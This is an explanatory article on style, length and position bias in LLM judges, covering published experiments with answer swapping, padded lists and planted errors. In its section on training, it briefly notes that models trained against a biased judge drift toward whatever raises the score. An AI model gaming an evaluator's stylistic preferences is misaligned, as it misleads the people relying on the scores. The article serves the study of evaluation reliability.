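# Style bias and spurious correlations in LLM judges

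## LLM judges, style and spurious correlations

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that someone prompts or trains to score answers or choose the better of two. The answers usually come from other language models. Developers use LLM judges to rank models, test products and train new models, mostly because human raters are slow and expensive. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly found that features such as an answer's length, headings and tone also affect judges' decisions. When this happens, a model can rise in a ranking by writing in the style the judge favours, without becoming more accurate.

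Setting up a judge takes little more than a prompt. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gave the method its usual name and published prompts for it. Shortened and paraphrased, their prompt for two answers runs like this:

> Below are a question and two answers, A and B. Decide which answers the question better. Weigh accuracy, helpfulness, depth and detail. Ignore the order and length of the answers. Explain your choice briefly, then finish with "A", "B" or "tie".

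In a pairwise comparison, an LLM judges which of two answers to the same question is better. The developer pastes the question and both answers into the prompt and takes the last word of the judge's reply as the verdict. Some prompts allow a tie, while others force a choice. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) also lists a version with separate verdicts for a tie between two good answers and a tie between two bad ones. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins against the same opponent over many questions.

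The alternative is to show the judge one answer at a time and ask for a score, often from 1 to 10. This takes far fewer judgments when there are many models, since 100 models make 4,950 possible pairs on every question but only 100 answers to score. But Zheng and colleagues point out that separate scores can miss small differences between two answers and are likely to shift more when the developer changes the judge model. The two methods also don't always agree. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) note in *LLMs-as-Judges* that a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, yet not choose the higher-scoring one when it sees them side by side. So a bias that shows up in one format may be absent in the other.

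### Why developers use judges, and where the verdicts go

Before LLM judges, automatic grading mostly meant counting the words an answer shared with a reference text. This works poorly for questions with many good answers. People can grade such answers, but not hundreds of thousands of them. LLM judges can work at that scale, and they also give reasons. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, October 2026) put the cost of 1,000 pairwise verdicts at $7.28 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and $2.59 with GPT-6.1 Sol, at three to five seconds per verdict.

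The early evidence on quality was also encouraging. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of the comparisons where both picked a winner, while the experts agreed with each other in 81%. With ties included, the figures drop to 66% and 63%. These results come from a 2023 model and 80 questions. They also don't explain why GPT-4 and the experts agreed. If both are biased toward tidy lists, that shared bias would raise their agreement.

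Many of LLM judges' verdicts end up on leaderboards. AlpacaEval, for example, ranks models by their win rate against a fixed opponent on 805 instructions. Companies also use judges to test products before release. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on Google's guidance for these companies, which lists a preference for longer answers and undue weight on grammar or formatting among the known faults. Google recommends using a separate judge for each criterion, so that polished writing doesn't raise the score for factual accuracy.

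Judges' verdicts arguably matter most in training. Developers can use them directly as a training signal or use them to train a reward model, which learns from preference data to give answers a numerical score and is mostly used to train other models. If the score is biased, a model trained against it drifts towards whatever raises the score.

Zheng and colleagues' data contain an early hint of the gap between a judge's score and a model's ability. They fine-tuned a small model, LLaMA-7B, on about 3,000 conversations. GPT-4's average score for its answers rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, while its result on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. Fine-tuning on about 77 times as much conversation text barely changed the GPT-4 score (6.00) but raised the MMLU result to 47.1. They think a small dataset can quickly teach a style that GPT-4 scores highly. That's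 probably part of the explanation, but the original LLaMA-7B had never learned to respond as an assistant, so some of the increase must be a real gain in usefulness.

### Style and substance

Take the question "Who first landed on the Moon, and when?" A plain answer might be:

> Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969. Michael Collins stayed in orbit.

A decorated answer makes the same claims:

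> - 🚀 **Landed:** Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin
> - 📅 **Date:** 20 July 1969
> - 🛰️ **Stayed in orbit:** Michael Collins

And a wrong answer keeps the decoration but changes a digit:

> - 🚀 **Landed:** Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin
> - 📅 **Date:** 20 July 1968
> - 🛰️ **Stayed in orbit:** Michael Collins

Substance is what an answer claims and whether those claims are correct, complete and safe. Style is whatever can change while the claims stay the same, such as layout, tone, wording and padding. The decorated answer differs from the plain one only in style and from the wrong one only in substance.

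Style bias occurs when style shifts a judge's verdict in a way that the standard it is meant to apply doesn't justify. Beauty bias is the form that favours attractive formatting, such as headings, bold type and emojis. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) define it for their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, as a preference for "aesthetically pleasing formatting, even when the content is incorrect". Their example pairs the plain statement that 0.9 is greater than 0.11 with a bold "Analysis Summary" that concludes the opposite. Gu and colleagues include the same tendency under style bias and mention emojis as a trigger. Both definitions focus on invalid content, where the bias does the most harm. But a judge of accuracy that picks the decorated Moon answer over the plain one also shows beauty bias, even though neither answer contains a mistake.

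Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers even when they are no better. For example, a padded answer about the Moon might open with a sentence on humanity's long fascination with the night sky and end by repeating the date. Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it appears in the judge's prompt. It isn't a style bias, but experiments on style have to control for it, usually by swapping the order of the answers.

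A judge may choose the wrong answer because it lacks the relevant knowledge, such as the date of the Moon landing, and not because it is biased. Zhou and colleagues call such failures judgment errors, and give the example of accepting 7 as the square root of 36. Comparing verdicts before and after a change in style separates these errors from bias. If a judge picks 1969 over 1968 when both answers are in plain prose, but picks 1968 once that answer is decorated, the decoration changed the verdict. Zhou and colleagues use this comparison in their measure, which is the share of initially correct verdicts that become wrong after the style changes.

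### The basic test

Write s(q, a) for the score that a judge gives to answer a on question q. If a and a′ differ only in style, an unbiased judge gives

s(q, a) = s(q, a′).

If a judge of accuracy gives the plain Moon answer a 9, it should give the decorated one a 9 too. If it compares the two directly, it should call a tie. Any other answer b that loses to the plain version should also lose to the decorated one. Two versions of an answer that are meant to differ in only one feature are called a counterfactual pair, and much of the research on style bias is about how to make good ones.

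Many judges give different verdicts when they get the same prompt twice. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, therefore state the condition for expected scores, meaning that the average over many runs should stay the same. For pairwise verdicts, Lukassen and colleagues send each original prompt twice, count how often the verdict changes by itself, and attribute only the changes beyond that to style. On everyday questions, Claude Haiku 5.5 repeated only about 91% of its verdicts, so without this correction, about nine changes per hundred verdicts would have been wrongly attributed to the cue being tested.

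The equation also rules out bias in either direction, so a judge fails whether it marks an answer up or down for its emojis. Lukassen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, whereas all five of the 2026 LLM judges they tested (Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8 Flash) penalized it. An experiment that pads only the worse answer would miss this bias, because a judge that penalizes padding would look accurate. Lukassen and colleagues also padded the better answer, and all five judges changed their verdicts often enough to count as biased. Emotional tone swayed the 2026 judges about as much as it swayed the older ones.

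The test's weakness is that the answers may differ in more than style. Language models write most of the altered answers, and a model that rewrites an explanation in an angry tone may also make it less clear. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that this may be true of their rewrites, and Gu and colleagues raise a similar concern about padding, which can make an answer less fluent even when it adds no claims. Xu and colleagues reduced this risk by having people check that the padded and re-toned answers kept the same rated quality. Even a change of layout can alter an answer's substance. Turning an argument into bullet points tends to remove the word "because", and with it a claim about cause.

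### Three reasons why long answers might win

Often the only evidence is a record of past verdicts, with no counterfactual pairs. If longer answers won more often in that record, there are at least three possible explanations, one of which is that the judge is biased toward length.

Longer answers may win because the judge rewards length itself, so that a padded answer beats a concise one with the same content. They may also win because better models happen to write more. Ability is then a confounder, a third factor that affects both length and the verdict and so makes the two move together. In that case the verdicts are correct, but making an answer longer would not help it win. A third possibility is that the extra text helps the reader, because it contains a worked example, a warning or a step that the short answer skipped.

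Only a reward for length itself is a bias, but all three explanations can produce the same upward-sloping line on a chart, so the chart alone can't show which one is correct. A link between a feature and a verdict (or a human label) is a spurious correlation when it doesn't reflect quality.

Finding out whether a model wins because of its answers' length, their useful detail or its own ability requires editing the answers. For example, a model might write 300-word answers and win 70% of its comparisons. Researchers could cut the filler, keep every claim and run the comparisons again. If the win rate collapses, the judge was rewarding length. Otherwise, the model's ability or useful detail explains its wins, and cutting some of the detail would help to show which.

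Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tested how answer length affects a November 2023 version of GPT-4 as a judge in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. They repeated each GPT-4 answer three times, which tripled its length without adding information, and the tripled answers won less than half the time against GPT-4's normal answers. Answers written under a prompt to ramble through broad, unrelated details lost heavily. Answers written under a prompt to be thorough beat the normal ones, and normal ones beat concise ones. Hu and colleagues conclude that length affects the judge's preferences mainly through the amount of information an answer contains.

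That is good evidence against the simplest form of the bias, in which a judge rewards every extra word, but it doesn't rule out subtler forms in GPT-4. A judge could penalize a text that repeats itself three times, because the flaw is so obvious, and still reward a polished paragraph of filler. An answer with more information also isn't necessarily more useful to the person who asked. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 voted for a long answer where humans chose the concise one.

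An ideal judge's preferences may still correlate with length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that people often prefer more detailed answers and sometimes ask for them outright. Forcing the correlation to zero could therefore remove part of what people actually prefer. Results on length from 2023 and 2024 also don't describe today's judges, since the 2026 models that Lukassen and colleagues tested penalize padding.

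### Biased by what standard?

Style bias is defined relative to the standard a judge is meant to apply. Experimenters use three standards: known correct answers, human preference, and the judge's own instructions.

Tests of style bias are least ambiguous when the questions have known correct answers. To test for formatting bias, *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) pairs wrong solutions to school maths problems, formatted with typeset equations and step headers, with correct solutions in plain text. A judge asked to assess correctness has made an error if it picks the wrong solution, and no human raters are needed to confirm this. The drawback is that most chatbot requests have no known correct answer.

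Judges can be tested against human preferences on far more kinds of tasks, including essays and advice, but those preferences reflect human taste. If readers prefer bold type, a judge that copies this preference will score well for it. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) adds that agreement with human preferences can hide differences between individual judges. One of the four judge models in that study lacked the length bias of the other three.

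Instructions seem the fairest standard for a judge, since it is then held only to what it was told to do, but they can conflict. Zheng and colleagues tell the judge to ignore length and also to consider depth and level of detail, which are hard to supply without using more words.

The three standards can give different results for the same pair of answers. For example, the plain and decorated Moon answers tie according to the answer key, since both are right. Readers might well prefer the decorated one because it is easier to scan. But if the judge's prompt is to pick the answer that would work better read aloud by a voice assistant, the plain one should win. Under that prompt, a judge that picks the decorated answer matches the readers' preference but is biased according to the answer key and the prompt.

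*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave judges the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the notation that produces headings, bold type and lists, so the intended verdict was a tie. On 30 of the pairs, two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time on average, GPT-4o 53%, and four other judges between 73% and 97%. GPT-4o has no style bias worth mentioning when compared with the annotators, but even the annotators lean slightly towards markdown when compared with the intended tie (although two people and 30 pairs can't establish much about a lean of that size). The other four judges look biased by either standard.

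It is harder to say whether the 2026 judges' preference against padding is a fault. It is one under their prompt, which told them to ignore length, but a reader who hates filler would consider it good judgment. Lukassen and colleagues note that tone and style may matter more to the verdict when a judge stands in for a human's impression, such as whether a layperson would find an explanation helpful. How much style should count as part of quality is also unresolved for Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers.

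## The first experiments: answer order, padded lists and word counts

In March 2023 the developers of Vicuna, an open chatbot with 13 billion parameters, published a comparison of chatbots that used GPT-4 as the judge. Other researchers soon copied the method. Within about three months several groups were testing the judge itself, starting with the order of the two answers in the prompt because that was the easiest thing to change.

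### Swapping the answers

Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, reused Vicuna's 80 questions and its judging prompt. The prompt shows two answers, asks for a score from 1 to 10 for each, and includes an instruction not to let their order affect the judgment. Wang and colleagues ran every comparison twice and swapped the answers the second time. They then calculated a conflict rate:

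conflict rate = questions on which the result changes after the swap ÷ all questions.

The result is a win, tie or loss for a particular model, so a judge is consistent if it picks Vicuna in both orders, but not if it picks "Assistant 1" in both. The judges were GPT-4 and the March 2023 version of ChatGPT. They compared Vicuna with ChatGPT and with Alpaca-13B, a weaker open model.

| Judge | Vicuna's opponent | Vicuna's win rate when listed first | Vicuna's win rate when listed second | Conflict rate |
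|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca | 92.5% | 92.5% | 5.0% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca | 37.5% | 90.0% | 52.5% |

With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna beat ChatGPT on 2 of the 80 questions when its answer came first and on 66 when it came second. A test using only one order would have shown a large loss or a large win for Vicuna, depending on the order. ChatGPT tended to favour the second answer and GPT-4 the first. Win rates alone can miss this problem. When GPT-4 compared Vicuna with Alpaca, it gave Vicuna a 92.5% win rate in both orders, even though four of its verdicts changed when the order was swapped.

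Swapping the answers changed both judges' verdicts much less often in the comparison with Alpaca than in the one with ChatGPT. A simple model explains why. Suppose answer x deserves to score d points more than answer y, and the judge adds b bonus points to whichever answer comes first. Then x leads by d + b when it comes first and by d − b when it comes second. The winner changes only if the bonus is larger than the real gap, so a one-point bonus overturns a lead of half a point but not one of three points. GPT-4's verdicts fit this pattern, often changing when the two scores were within a point of each other and staying fairly stable when the gap was three points or more.

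Wang and colleagues proposed two automatic corrections. The first has the judge explain before it scores, and averages the scores from three replies. Vicuna's prompt asked for the scores first, and because a language model writes its reply from start to finish, the explanation couldn't influence them. The second correction runs the judge with the answers in both orders and averages each answer's scores. In the simple model above, this cancels the bonus, and x leads by exactly d.

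To check whether the corrections made the verdicts more accurate, three of the paper's authors labelled the 80 comparisons between Vicuna and ChatGPT themselves and took the majority view. GPT-4's agreement with that majority rose from 52.7% to 58.7% with the first correction and to 62.5% with both. ChatGPT's rose from 44.4% to 53.2% and then 58.7%. Some of the gain from the second correction comes from taking more samples. With six verdicts in a single order instead of three in each order, GPT-4 reached 60.9% and ChatGPT 55.6%. The swap therefore added the equivalent of one to three questions out of 80, which is weak evidence that it improves accuracy. The conflict rates are the main argument for swapping. The human annotators matched the majority 71.7% of the time on average, but that figure is inflated because each annotator's own vote counted towards the majority.

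The conflict rate also depends on the prompt. When Wang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to name the better answer instead of scoring both, its rate on the same comparison fell from 82.5% to 50.0%.

Zheng and colleagues ran a harder version of the test in June 2023. They had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, producing pairs so similar that even people sometimes couldn't tell the answers apart. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured the first answer. This was true of GPT-3.5 too, although the ChatGPT judge in the other study, which used the same model, had favoured the second.

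Part of Claude-v1's bias toward the first answer apparently came from the label "Assistant A" rather than the position. With the default prompt, it favoured the first answer in 75.0% of cases. When Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants, it favoured the first answer in 11.2% of cases and the second in 28.7%. Swapping two answers can change their labels as well as their positions, and it takes another experiment to separate the two effects.

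### A larger test with three measures

A year later, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) repeated the swap on a much larger scale in *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Study of Position Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. (Soumik's 2026 comparison of markdown and plain prose has the same main title.) They collected more than 150,000 judgments from 15 judges, including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, all now old models. About 40 models answered the questions in MT-Bench and software development tasks in a benchmark called DevBench, and the judges compared each answer with a fixed baseline.

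A judge that picks winners at random can also change its verdict when the order of the answers is swapped, so Shi and colleagues first measure repetition stability. They send the same prompt several times and take the share of runs that produce the most common verdict. A judge that replies A, A and B scores two thirds on that prompt, and one that always gives the same verdict scores 1.

Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same result in both orders, so it is one minus the conflict rate.

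Preference fairness describes which way the inconsistent verdicts lean. It runs from −1, when every pair goes to whichever answer comes first, to 1, when every pair goes to whichever comes second. Shi and colleagues' formula looks complicated, but it simplifies. If r of n pairs go to the second answer in both orders and p go to the first in both orders, the score is

(r − p) / n.

For example, a judge that is consistent on 70 of 100 pairs, favours the second position on 20 and favours the first on 10 has a position consistency of 0.70 and a preference fairness of 0.10. A preference fairness of 0 can mean that the judge is consistent on every pair or that it favours each position equally often, so it should be read together with position consistency.

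Most of the capable judges had a repetition stability above 0.85, and GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were above 0.95. So when these judges changed their verdicts after a swap, it was mostly not because of noise. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both had a position consistency of 0.82, against 0.57 for the smaller Claude 3 Haiku. The direction of the bias was less stable across benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no bias on MT-Bench (0.01) but favoured the second answer on DevBench (0.22), while GPT-4 went from 0.02 to −0.13, which means it favoured the first answer on DevBench. Neither answer length nor prompt length explained much of the bias.

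Shi and colleagues explain consistency mainly by the quality gap between the answers. They estimate this gap from the model's win rate against the baseline, counting every inconsistent pair as half a win. The further the win rate is from 50%, the larger the gap, and consistency rises steadily as the gap grows.

This finding is less informative than it looks, because the estimated gap depends partly on how consistent the judge is. If a judge contradicts itself on every pair, the win rate is exactly 50% and the estimated gap is zero, however different the answers are. A win rate of 90% is only possible if at least 80% of the verdicts are consistent. Some of the upward slope therefore comes from how the win rate is calculated. The conclusion is probably still right, since Wang and colleagues found the same pattern without using a win rate, when they grouped individual questions by the gap between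 the two answers' scores.

Both studies measured the effect of answer order, and neither tested whether a judge prefers a longer, friendlier or better-formatted answer. Later papers often cite them, though, as evidence that LLM judges are biased in general. For example, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) credits Wang and colleagues with cataloguing verbosity bias and judges' preference for their own answers.

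Later research on style borrowed from the answer-order experiments a test that holds content fixed. Swapping the order of two answers doesn't change their words, so a difference in quality can't explain a new verdict, and researchers don't need to know which answer is better. Style experiments follow the same logic but can't be quite as clean, because making a counterfactual pair means editing the answer.

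### Padded lists

The MT-Bench paper contains one of the earliest tests of whether LLM judges favor padded answers. Zheng and colleagues picked 23 answers that included a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased list in front of the original. An answer with five points now had ten, and the first five only reworded the last five. The judge compared the padded answer with the original and failed if it called the padded one better.

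Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 91.3% of the answers, or 21 of the 23. GPT-4 failed on 8.7%, which is two.

As a control, Zheng and colleagues showed the judges two identical answers, and the judges always declared a tie. So the weaker judges could recognize equally good answers when the texts matched word for word, but not when one text repeated everything. This is strong evidence of verbosity bias in those two models, since the extra list gives the reader more to read without adding anything useful.

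GPT-4's result is harder to interpret. Two failures in 23 answers don't rule out a true failure rate of 20%. The test is also lenient, because a judge can pass by declaring a tie even though the padded answer is arguably worse. As with Hu and colleagues' tripled answers, the repetition is so obvious that a judge could reject it and still reward subtler padding. The 23 answers do show that verbosity bias differed greatly between judges in 2023, so a result from one judge is weak evidence about another.

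### Counting words

The third early result came from a study of training data, *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023). Yizhong Wang, Hamish Ivison and colleagues fine-tuned the same LLaMA base models on 12 collections of instructions and answers, and on mixtures of them. They had GPT-4 compare each model's answers to AlpacaEval's 805 instructions with those of Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. They randomized the order of the answers, so position bias should not have favoured any model.

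The win rates of the 13-billion-parameter models ranged from 3.2% to 70.5%. They correlated at 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens (distinct words or parts of words) in a model's answers, so a straight-line fit to those counts accounts for about 92% of the variation in win rates. Knowledge was a much worse predictor. The model trained on Flan V2, a collection built from older language-processing datasets, scored 50.6 on the knowledge test MMLU and won 3.2% of its comparisons. The model trained on Open Assistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers, scored 43.3 and won 58.1%.

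The study can't show that GPT-4 was rewarding word counts, because nobody edited the answers to test it. Training data is a confounder, since it differed between the models and affected much more than length. The answers in Flan V2 average 31 tokens, because many of them come from tasks that need only a short reply. Those in ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots, average 358. A model trained on Flan V2 will probably give a terse reply to a request for a travel plan, and a judge should mark it down for that.

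Two further details weaken the case for a crude length bias. Repeating a sentence adds no unique tokens, so a count of unique tokens measures variety more than padding. The correlation is also between averages for a small number of models, so it could be very high even if length were a poor guide to which of two answers wins. Yizhong Wang and colleagues doubt that GPT-4 was "merely counting unique tokens", given how well it does on other tasks.

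The human ratings offer better evidence that something was wrong with GPT-4's ranking. GPT-4 gave a win rate of 48.6% to the 7B version of TÜLU, which was trained on both human-written answers and answers from OpenAI's models. It gave 43.4% to a 65B model trained only on the human-written part of that data. But when 18 expert annotators rated answers to 332 instructions one at a time, they accepted more of the larger model's. An acceptable answer had to address the request, contain no significant errors and avoid repetition. The larger model was also far ahead on benchmarks, scoring 60.0 on school maths problems against the smaller model's 25.0.

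So a model can win more comparisons while giving fewer acceptable answers. That doesn't prove GPT-4 misjudged individual pairs. The annotators judged whether an answer was good enough, while GPT-4 judged whether it was better than Davinci-003's, so a plain but correct answer could satisfy the annotators and still lose the comparison. The two evaluations also used different sets of instructions. Still, the result raised doubts about using the win rate to measure ability, and AlpacaEval later began adjusting its win rates for length.

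Some studies from 2026 still find correlations with length, but not all do. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models summarize 200 science articles from the *Guardian* and four LLM judges compare the summaries. The longer summary won about 74% of the decided comparisons. A program then made the models revise their summaries until almost all were close to a tenth of the article's length, and the longer one won about 57%. The revisions may have changed the content too, so the drop can't be attributed to length alone. On MT-Bench, by contrast, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 judges. They used a single prompt and warn against generalizing from it. A dozen extra words in a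 summary may well add another fact, which might explain part of the difference between the two studies' results.

### Position bias in 2026

Judging each pair of answers in both orders has become a common precaution. For example, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) do this for every pairwise comparison in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* and average the two results. Findings conflict on whether judges still need this precaution.

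Norman and colleagues measured how far each judge's share of verdicts for the first answer was from 50%. On MT-Bench the distance was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, but 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. Larger models generally did better, but there were exceptions, such as GPT-5.4, which was 8.3 points away while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini was only 1.3. Qwen 3 8B also had the highest repeatability of any judge in the study, at 0.992, so a judge can be consistent from run to run and still be biased.

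Like preference fairness, this measure can hide changes of verdict, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Norman and colleagues also report how often the verdict changed after a swap. For the 16 judges they tested this way, the median was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder benchmark with objectively correct answers. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 12.7% on MT-Bench to 38.0% on JudgeBench, while the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell.

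Other 2026 studies found much more instability. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, eight judges gave inconsistent verdicts 31.4% of the time on average, and even the most consistent one did so 24.4% of the time. Zarei and colleagues used summaries of matched length and did not allow ties. They found inconsistency rates from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

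The same judge can also show quite different order biases from one study to the next. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points from an even split on MT-Bench. But on SummEval, a set of news summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) counted 908 comparisons in which Haiku's verdict depended on the order. In both orders, Haiku chose whichever summary came second in 794 of these comparisons and whichever came first in only one. GPT-4o-mini also leaned towards the second summary on SummEval, but in Yagubyan's test the first answer won the majority of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions.

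Zarei and colleagues have a plausible explanation for some of these contradictions. They placed the article either before or after the two summaries, and in seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. With the article at the top, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first in both orders on 52% of pairs, and whichever came second on 1%. With the article at the bottom, those figures were 7% and 26%. A judge's apparent preference for the first answer may therefore depend as much on the prompt's layout as on the model.

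They suggest that judges choose by position when they can't tell which summary is better. Their data only partly support this, because the pairs with inconsistent verdicts were barely more alike in wording or structure than the others, though two summaries can be equally good without being alike. If the idea is right, letting judges declare a tie should help, but that change alone increased the total disagreement between the two orders in six of eight cases. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never declared a tie, but in the tests with the article at the top, its disagreement still rose from 53% to 70%.

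The judges did better when they assessed each criterion separately, wrote an analysis before comparing the summaries and could declare a tie. This cut disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with judging each criterion without the analysis or the tie option. Much of that stability came from ties, though. The judges declared a tie in both orders in more than half of the comparisons and picked the same winner both times in only 9% to 29%.

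It is also unclear how much reasoning before a verdict helps. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that position bias shrinks as models get larger and nearly disappears in models that reason at length before replying, but it tested multiple-choice questions and searches through documents, not judging. Norman and colleagues tested judges as recent as March 2026, but switched reasoning off wherever a model had it built in. In Zarei and colleagues' experiment, GPT-OSS-120b reasoned before judging and was the most consistent of the four judges when forced to choose. Swapping the order of the summaries still changed about a quarter of its verdicts, some of them perhaps by chance.

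## Planted errors: how judges weigh wrong facts against poor style

Swapping or padding answers shows whether a judge reacts to something it should ignore, but not how large that reaction is compared with the effect of a false claim. To compare the two, researchers have deliberately added factual errors to some answers and stylistic flaws to others, then looked at which kind judges penalized more. The two best-known studies of this kind, *Style Over Substance* and *Style Outweighs Substance*, used judges from 2023 and 2024. Their evidence that judges put style above substance is weaker than either title suggests.

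### Twelve versions of each answer

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, took 40 of the 80 Vicuna questions and left out topics such as maths, coding and creative writing, so that ordinary people could judge the answers. (A conference published the paper in 2025, but its judges are from 2023.) GPT-4 answered each question in six ways:

- correctly
- with one minor factual error
- with about three minor factual errors
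- with about three major factual errors
- as an advanced learner of English who makes spelling mistakes
- as an intermediate learner who makes grammatical mistakes

It wrote each of these at about 100 words and again at about 50, for a total of twelve versions. Wu and Aji checked all of them by hand and edited those that lacked the intended mistakes.

For a question about coping with stress, the minor errors included an invented meditation teacher and advice to sleep for ten hours. The major ones included advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day and to practise "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga. The intermediate learner's advice was sound, but it was written in sentences like "Deal with stress, you can do exercise regularly, practicing a meditation".

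Twelve versions make 66 pairs, and showing each pair in both orders for 40 questions gives 5,280 comparisons. GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each judged all 5,280, and 377 crowd workers together judged the same set. Twenty experts, all with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200.

Wu and Aji turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. The ratings average 1000, and the gap between two of them predicts how often A beats B, with a tie counted as half a win:

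expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400)).

A lead of 100 points therefore predicts a score of 64%. The table leaves out the short versions that contain mistakes.

| Version | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
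| Three minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Three major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

GPT-4 rated a long answer with three minor errors 110 points above a short correct one, which predicts that the flawed answer would win about 65% of the time. It also preferred answers with three major factual errors to answers with bad grammar. Claude 1.3 agreed on both points, so GPT-4's verdicts weren't just the result of judging its own text.

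The experts agreed with the LLM judges about length more than the paper's title suggests. With GPT-4 as judge, halving a correct answer lowered its rating by 386 points, and adding three major errors lowered it by 621. With the experts, the reductions were 133 and 270. The experts' ratings span a narrower range because they often declared ties, but in both cases halving the answer lowered its rating roughly half as much as adding the errors. The prompt also asked judges to consider "level of details", so some preference for the longer answer was consistent with the instructions.

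GPT-4 and the experts differed on grammar. Bad grammar lowered scores from GPT-4 by 711 points, more than the major factual errors did. It lowered scores from the experts by 54 points, which could be chance, since each version appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons. The experts also scored bad grammar 216 points above major errors, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance.

The crowd workers barely distinguished the versions. They rated those with factual errors like Floga at 1025 and those with bad grammar at 1015. Wu and Aji conclude that most of the workers didn't check facts.

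GPT-4 detected factual errors, since its ratings fell steadily as the errors got worse. When Wu and Aji read its explanations, they found cases where it had identified the errors and still chose the longer answer. A judge can therefore miss an error or give it too little weight, and the rating alone doesn't show which happened.

### A separate rating for each quality

As a remedy, Wu and Aji replaced the single verdict with three, on accuracy, helpfulness and language, and calculated separate Elo ratings for each. They tried asking GPT-4 all three questions in a single prompt and also using one prompt per question.

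| Version | GPT-4 overall | Accuracy, asked with the others | Accuracy, asked alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1482 | 1284 | 1200 |
| Correct, 50 words | 1096 | 1146 | 1158 |
| One minor factual error | 1415 | 1221 | 1120 |
| Three minor factual errors | 1206 | 1054 | 993 |
| Three major factual errors | 861 | 805 | 794 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1213 | 1178 | 1139 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 771 | 911 | 1018 |

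When the prompt asked only about accuracy, the short correct answer moved above every version with a factual error, and the answer with bad grammar moved above those with major errors. Halving a correct answer now lowered its score by 42 points. With the combined prompt, halving still lowered the score by 138 points, and a long answer with one minor error still beat the short correct one. Wu and Aji suspect that when a judge gives the ratings together, they influence each other, even if the judge is instructed to keep them separate.

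Separate prompts didn't completely remove the problem. The answers with grammatical mistakes contain no planted factual errors, yet when judged on accuracy alone, they were rated 182 points below the correct answers and 102 below those with a minor factual error. Some of this gap may be fair, because broken grammar can make an answer's claims unclear, but the rest looks like style bias.

The same change did little for the crowd workers. On accuracy, they gave short correct answers 963 points and short answers with several major errors 955, perhaps because they hadn't checked the facts. Asking about accuracy separately can help judges who notice errors but give them too little weight, but not judges who don't check for errors. Someone also still has to decide how much each rating should count.

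### Five scores and an overall verdict

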